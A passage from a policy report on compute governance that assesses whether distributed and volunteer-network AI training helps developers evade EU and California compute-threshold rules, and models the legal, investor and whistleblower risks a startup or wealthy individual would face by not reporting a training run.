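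Epoch AI then extends the calculation to 10,000 sites, which is about 4.4 eightfold increases from one site. If each increase multiplies the compute needed for an equally good model by 1.5, the developer needs about six times as much. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies. The true penalty could be smaller, since larger models lose less from distributed training, or larger if thousands of copies diverge in ways that eight don't.

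This inefficiency is also a legal disadvantage, because compute thresholds count wasted operations as well as useful ones. A 10^25 FLOP run spread across eight sites produces a model about as good as a 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP run at one site. A developer that follows the rules would therefore take on the European safety duties with a weaker model than if it had used the same compute at one site.

### Volunteer and token-funded networks

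Networks of volunteers accept these losses because they have no large cluster. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest run of this kind. Training the 72.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but less than 5% of the European threshold.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and the organisers rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network. They expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which cost about $1,500 a day to rent on demand in November 2026. This ruled out people with ordinary home computers.

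Participants sent only the largest changes to the model, 64 out of every 4,096, and rounded each to 2 bits. This let them train for 20 minutes and then exchange data in 70 seconds, over connections of 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. Their chips were training about 94% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

An open network also has to check strangers' work. The software tested whether updates improved the model and whether participants had trained on the data assigned to them. On average, about 24 participants submitted an update in each round and the software used 17, so roughly 30% of the submitted work went unused. Participation was lower than planned for part of the run, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

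Covenant-72B was much better than earlier models trained over the internet. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 under the same conditions. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6, although Meta trained it on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data make such comparisons imprecise.

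The network was still too small for a threshold-scale run. With the maximum of 20 participants per round, the published batch sizes imply a speed of about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at that speed would take almost four years. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the same network's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which would shorten this to about four months. It isn't clear why the two figures differ.

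### Why the networks are unlikely to catch up

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier models has recently grown about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

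Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough chips to keep growing that fast. It compares them with two existing projects:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work.
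- Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates from these comparisons that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Even 30 times Covenant-72B's compute would exceed the European threshold. However, compute increased eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than at the frontier. Two runs can't establish a trend, but they give little sign that the gap is closing.

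Money is also limited. By mid-2025, six prominent startups working on distributed training had raised a combined $145 million or so, according to Kryś and colleagues. That is less than the cost of renting H100s for one 10^26 FLOP run.

### What a middle-tier developer gains and loses

A cluster for a 10^25 run needs only about 4 megawatts, so a middle-tier developer gains little from spreading its electricity demand over several sites. The difficulty is renting thousands of chips in one place during a shortage. A developer that can train across two or three smaller clusters doesn't have to wait for a large one, and it can add chips it already owns.

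Training across all 24,000 chips in Voltage Park's original fleet, instead of on the largest rentable cluster, would cut a 10^26 run from two years to four months, or up to six months if the developer trained long enough to make up for the loss from using six sites. Few middle-tier developers could rent a provider's whole fleet, though, and other customers were already using Voltage Park's chips.

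Scattered chips may also be cheaper. A developer using eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result, so it saves money only if the chips cost more than a third less. At the November 2026 reserved price of $3.26 for an H100, it would have to pay less than about $2.17. With only two sites, the extra compute needed is close to zero, so almost any discount would save money.

Nobody seems to have shown that such savings are common. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for standard cost models that compare the full price of training on centralised and decentralised hardware. It says the comparison will probably depend heavily on model size, training method and how scattered the chips are. Sarı found a wide range of rental prices, which suggests that bargains exist, but the cheapest providers may offer only a few chips.

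A middle-tier developer also has fewer staff to handle the complications of distributed training, such as negotiating with several providers and keeping a run going when a site drops out. With DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, so a company with a handful of security staff has more places to protect from theft. Theft matters less to a volunteer network that plans to publish its model, and a hyperscaler controls its own buildings.

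For most developers in this tier, distributed training is a useful second choice when the rental market is tight. Prime Intellect's move to a single cluster fits this pattern.

### How much it could help with evasion

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that hardware below proposed registration limits would cost about $31 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run and $3.8 billion for a 10^26 FLOP run. A middle-tier developer could afford the first but hardly the second, so any advantage distributed training gives this tier is for runs near 10^25 FLOP.

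Both figures are uncertain because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. Covenant-72B, the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods, used about one-twentieth of 10^25 FLOP. The registration limits are only proposals that no government appears to have adopted, so a developer currently gains nothing by staying below them.

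Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made the broader case against thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024). He argued that falling compute prices force regulators to keep raising thresholds to spare small companies, while better algorithms let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. Distributed training adds another problem, because a rule that counts each facility's compute separately can miss a large run spread over several of them.

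Ball wasn't especially worried about the leading AI companies doing this, and he accepted that training across thousands of sites might never work well. But he thought progress was likely because nearly everyone in AI would benefit from it, including startups and universities that could share their chips. The 2026 experiments support him on that point.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations, and governments could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Linking many small sites would also require large fibre-building projects, which are hard to hide. Reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs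 less communication, according to Transformer.

Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for frontier models, but parts of it don't apply to a training run near 10^25 FLOP. Far more than a dozen companies can manage a run of that size, and Mistral probably did so with 3,800 chips. Their argument about fibre is also weaker now, because Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links that data centres can often already get. Cloud companies' knowledge of their customers is still a strong safeguard, because a $60 million contract makes a middle-tier developer an important customer.

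However, each provider sees only its own customers. Kryś and colleagues say a run spread over several providers will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty. Ansari notes that authorities in the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

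Ball's argument applies better to methods of finding training runs than to the thresholds. The compute total under the European rule is the same whether a developer uses one site or eight. Distributed training also makes a 10^25 run only a little harder to find, because a single 4-megawatt cluster already attracts much less attention than Colossus.

### Which customers cloud providers have to identify

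*Know-your-customer* rules, which are common in banking, require a business to check its customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order applied the idea to foreign customers of American cloud companies, according to Ansari, and the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in 2024. The department doesn't appear to have ever finalized the rule, and President Trump later revoked the order. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have required checks.

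The closest American rule now in force is the export-control rule of November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of compute to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose parent companies are. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

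Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from those countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also counts the compute in linked data centres together, which answers Ball's objection for the customers it covers.

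The licence requirement covers few middle-tier developers outside China. Safe Superintelligence or Mistral could rent thousands of chips without triggering it. It matters much more for a company like DeepSeek, which may depend on chips rented abroad. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule could still change, since the Commerce Department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its export rules. The department now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited providing such capacity to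 Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### What each group gains

The table separates ordinary benefits from any help with evasion.

| Group | Ordinary benefit | Main cost | Possible benefit for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Large: they can draw power from many sites, use spare chips and lose less time to failures | Fibre, permits and more complex engineering | Very small: their sites and chip purchases are easy to find |
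| Volunteer and token-funded networks | Essential: they have no large cluster of their own | Lower efficiency, unused work and unreliable participation | Small for now: the largest run was public and reached 5% of the European threshold |
| Middle-tier developers | Modest: they can combine clusters when no provider has enough chips | About 1.5 times as much compute on eight sites, and more sites to protect | The largest of the three, but mainly near 10^25 FLOP and only under rules that depend on the size of each site |

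## What a startup or an individual risks by not reporting a run

A startup that hid a training run would probably risk far more from its investors' reaction than from fines. A rich individual who pays for everything alone doesn't face that risk, and so has less reason to comply with the law.

A startup or an individual can evade only a report that some law requires. At present, that is mostly the notice a developer must give the European Commission about a model above 10^25 FLOP that it offers in the EU. California requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model above 10^26 FLOP available to others, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that breaks either rule is therefore probably hiding how much compute it used for a public model.

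### Lying to officials

A developer that fails to notify the Commission breaks one rule, and it breaks a second if officials then ask how much compute it used and it gives a false answer. Uber escaped a penalty in Portland partly because it answered the city's subpoena.

Lying to a US federal agency about a matter it handles is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This applies to both billionaires and startup staff, but no federal agency currently requires reports on training runs. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It isn't clear that a false compute figure would count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

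### Directors' duties

Most venture-funded American startups register in Delaware, whose courts treat knowingly breaking the law as disloyalty to the company, even when it is profitable. Strine (2011), the judge in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, applied this principle to a coal company after an explosion killed 29 miners. Massey had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over an earlier fire, and its shareholders accused the directors of tolerating further safety violations. Strine wrote that directors cannot be loyal to a company "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

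Massey's charter, like many companies', protected its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but such protection doesn't cover disloyalty, so a founder who deliberately withheld a notification could be personally liable. A director who knew nothing about it probably wouldn't be, because shareholders have to prove that each director knew they were failing in their duty. Strine quotes an earlier decision that described this kind of claim as possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

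The Massey directors never faced a trial on these claims in Delaware. Strine's ruling was preliminary, and he allowed shareholders to vote on selling the company to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources. After the sale, the former shareholders could no longer sue on Massey's behalf, and the court dismissed their case in 2017, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017). Many successful startups are also sold, and the buyer would then normally control any claim against the founders and might decide not to pursue it.

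A billionaire who owns the whole company has even less to fear from this rule, since there are no other shareholders to sue.

### Investors, insurers and buyers

American law prohibits fraud in private share sales as well as on the stock market. If a startup raised money while assuring investors it met all its legal duties, an unreported run could make that assurance false. Investors could sue to recover their money, and the SEC could also bring a case, as it did against Zenefits. Either would have to show that the omission mattered to the investment. That would be easier with Mistral, which has a large European business, than with a startup that has few European customers.

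Investors also check a company's accounts, contracts and legal compliance before they buy shares, a process called *due diligence*. The purchase agreement normally includes *warranties*, the company's written assurances about these matters. If one proves false, the investors can demand compensation or better terms, as Zenefits' investors did. But due diligence might not reveal an unreported run if investors don't know the compute rules, or if the founders mislead them, as Zenefits did about its licences.

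Directors often rely on insurance to pay their legal costs and any damages. These policies commonly exclude deliberate lawbreaking, at least once a court has established it. Strine made the same point about Massey, where proof that the directors had the state of mind needed for liability might also have meant that the insurance didn't pay. Mondaq published advice in January 2026 telling company lawyers to check whether their directors' and employment insurance fits the risks created by SB 53.

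A buyer of the company would ask similar questions, and a company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious legal problems. An unreported run could therefore delay a sale or stock market listing, or lower the price. But a much worse scandal didn't prevent the sale of Massey. Alpha offered 27% more than Massey's share price on the day of the explosion, although the offer also reflected the value of the coal. The buyer of an AI startup would similarly get its chips and perhaps its staff, whatever happened to the model.

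A self-funded individual avoids most of these problems until they want outside money, as DeepSeek's founder eventually did. Investors can then ask about every earlier training run.

### Staff, customers and suppliers

A startup may depend on a few dozen researchers who can easily find other jobs. Some would probably leave if they learned the company had deceived a regulator. Business customers could leave too, particularly European companies that had built products on a model the Commission might withdraw from the market.

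Chip suppliers can do more damage by cutting off a customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the US government blacklisted the company. But Nvidia faced legal risks of its own if chips were being smuggled to China. A cloud provider risks much less when a customer fails to notify the Commission, and might wait to see what the regulator does.

An individual who already owns enough chips could keep training after a supplier cut them off, but would still need suppliers for the next generation of chips. Many billionaires also own other businesses that need licences, government contracts or public goodwill, and a scandal over the unreported run could hurt those businesses.

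### Why insiders matter

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways for governments to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Each could serve as a separate layer of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
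- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The last three rely on how hard it is for many people to keep the same secret. They need no new technology, while the first three still need much research and testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

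Insiders can also expose a run spread across many small sites, which would be harder to find by inspecting buildings or satellite images. Baker and colleagues add that an extremely decentralised network would probably involve many accomplices.

OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 named contributors, Meta's Llama 3 has 529 and Google's Gemini has 1,254, and many other employees at these companies might also know about a violation. Safe Superintelligence, with about 50 employees, has fewer people who could reveal one, and that number could fall further if AI systems do more of the research.

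Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 10% with ten people, 40% with 50 and 94% with 287. The true chances could be higher or lower, because the 1% is an assumption and people influence one another. Many researchers would know about the training run without knowing whether anyone had notified the Commission.

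### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. SB 53's protections also start only at 10^26 FLOP, so they don't help staff at a company whose largest run is just above the European threshold. The EU's whistleblower directive separately protects employees in Europe.

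An employee covered by SB 53 has a good chance of winning a retaliation case. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal or other punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report, and it may have to pay the employee's legal fees if it loses. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes internal reporting channels as a duty for all frontier developers. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel only at large ones, so a company like Safe Superintelligence wouldn't need one.

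In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) is critical overall but welcomes the law's protection for internal reports and its requirement to inform staff of their rights. The law offers no money to people who come forward.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law. To qualify, an employee would have to show that the startup misled investors about the run. In the Zenefits case, the company and its founder paid the SEC a total of about $984,000, just under the threshold for an award. If a company had no outside investors, there would normally be no securities case.

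The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a similar programme for export-control violations. The Commerce Department would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collected, and people could report anonymously, including through a lawyer. Foreign citizens would be eligible, which could matter in cases like Megaspeed's, where many potential witnesses work outside the United States. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back with double back pay. The bill wouldn't reward anyone for reporting an undeclared training run unless the developer had also broken export rules.

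The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill, was not yet law by early December 2026. A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The full House doesn't appear to have voted. In November, lawmakers were trying to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the whistleblower bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends.

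### How weak security could expose a run

Someone who steals the *model weights*, the parameters learned in training, can reveal a run even if every employee stays silent. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting weights.

| Level | Attacks the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
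| SL3 | Attacks by criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those same hackers' highest-priority operations |

A startup with few security staff will probably struggle to get past SL2. A rich individual can pay for better security, but would still have to recruit specialists and let them examine the systems.

Stolen weights show how many parameters the model has. They can also contain traces of the hardware, as DePue found when he linked DeepSeek's V4 models to Blackwell chips. They don't show how many tokens the developer used in training, so an investigator would need the training records to calculate the compute. A thief who got the weights might well find those records too.

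A developer trying to keep its run secret would have to pay for much of the cybersecurity that the EU's safety duties require, which reduces any saving from not reporting.

### When not reporting would pay

A simple model compares what a developer gains by not reporting with what it can expect to lose. In purely financial terms, evasion pays only if

B > D + p × (F + L)

- B is the value of avoiding everything the report would trigger.
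- D is the extra cost of training in a way that avoids attention, such as on several sites.
- p is the chance that someone discovers the evasion.
- F is the fine.
- L is every other loss after discovery, including the fall in the company's value.

Suppose investors value a startup at $5 billion and would cut that by 30% after a scandal, so L is $1.5 billion. If p is 10% and D is $20 million, the expected cost of evasion is $170 million before fines. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this kind, about $17 million, adds only $1.7 million.

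A developer gains much less by not reporting a run if the report would lead only to ordinary compliance work. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". For a developer without $500 million in revenue, the transparency report consists of seven basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the company. An employee could probably write it in a day, and the developer can include it in documents it already planned to publish.

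The EU's safety duties take much more work, and developers don't appear to have published their costs. As a rough assumption, ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 8% of a typical $60 million chip contract. A company that already tests and protects its models would spend less.

If D is $20 million, the startup would lose money by evading the rule even if nobody could ever discover it, because the saving, B, is only $5 million. But D may well be zero, because spreading a run over several sites doesn't remove the European duty, and a developer can break the rule without changing how it trains. Even then, the expected cost is about $152 million, roughly 30 times the saving.

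For a self-funded individual, suppose L is $60 million, the price of the chip contract, because discovery makes the model commercially useless. The maximum fine is the same.

| Chance of discovery | Startup, D = $20 million | Startup, D = 0 | Individual, D = $20 million | Individual, D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $35 million | $15 million | $21 million | $0.8 million |
| 10% | $172 million | $152 million | $28 million | $7.7 million |
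| 30% | $475 million | $455 million | $43 million | $23 million |
| 50% | $779 million | $759 million | $59 million | $39 million |

With D at zero and B at $5 million, evasion pays for the startup only if the chance of discovery is below about one in 300, and for the individual only if it is below about one in 15. The law's financial deterrent is therefore weaker for the individual, who may also be harder to catch because they probably have fewer employees who could report the run.

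### Why a ban is different from a report

If the law banned the model instead of requiring a report, the benefit of evasion, B, would be the value of the model. For a model worth $1 billion, evasion would clearly pay, because the startup's expected cost is about $172 million. The expected cost would exceed the benefit only if the chance of discovery were above about 65%.

A larger penalty wouldn't solve this problem. Even if discovery wiped out the whole $5 billion company, evasion would still pay if the chance of discovery were below about 20%. For the individual, if discovery also meant losing the model, the chance would have to be above 91% to deter evasion. To enforce a ban, a government would therefore need a good chance of finding violations, or non-financial penalties such as prison. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies on controlling the chips as well as prohibiting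 the training.

A reporting requirement can also work almost like a ban if the developer expects the regulator to act on the report. Suppose the startup sees a 2% chance that notifying the Commission will lead it to block the same $1 billion model. That adds $20 million to B, bringing it to $25 million, which still leaves reporting much cheaper than evasion. If D is zero, evasion becomes cheaper once that chance reaches about 15%. Regulators that want honest reports therefore have a reason to explain when they would restrict a model and when they would only ask for more information.

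### Where these estimates could be wrong

The 30% fall in value is a guess, but it is in line with the losses from two scandals, both far more serious than a missing notification. Zenefits' implied valuation fell by 56%. In the Massey case, the plaintiffs' expert estimated the lost value at $900 million to $1.4 billion, or 26% to 40% of the company's market value of about $3.5 billion.

Investors might hardly react. SpaceX sought $75 billion on the stock market despite xAI's unpermitted turbines. If L were zero, a 10% chance of the maximum European fine would have an expected cost of only $1.7 million, less than the $5 million the startup might save. But at the same odds, the expected cost would exceed the savings if L were more than $33 million. That is less than 1% of the value of a $5 billion company, so even a small reaction from investors could be enough.

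Founders may also misjudge p, the chance of discovery. If they think it is one in 1,000 when it is one in ten, they will calculate an expected cost of $1.5 million instead of $152 million. Employees at Zenefits used the founder's program for more than two years, and each month without consequences could have made using it seem safer. Successful founders have often taken risks that other people considered foolish, so they may be more likely than most to underestimate p. Publicly punishing a few evaders could correct that mistake better than raising the maximum fine.

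The losses of the person making the decision also differ from the company's. A founder who owns 20% of the startup would lose $300 million of the $1.5 billion, and perhaps their job. Venture investors can spread their money over dozens of companies, so they may accept a risk that would ruin a founder.

A developer that misses the two-week deadline can still notify the Commission before anyone finds out. California suspended half of Zenefits' penalty partly because the company had reported itself. Regulators that treat late reports leniently make it easier to correct a careless mistake, though too much leniency would give developers a reason to wait.

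A private owner may care about something other than profit. Someone who believes that building superintelligence first will shape history, or who objects to regulation on principle, could value B at far more than any fine or lost investment. Another owner might care so much about their reputation that they would not accept even a small chance of exposure. A fine of €15 million is unlikely to change either owner's mind. Without investors or independent directors, the company may have nobody with the power to overrule them.
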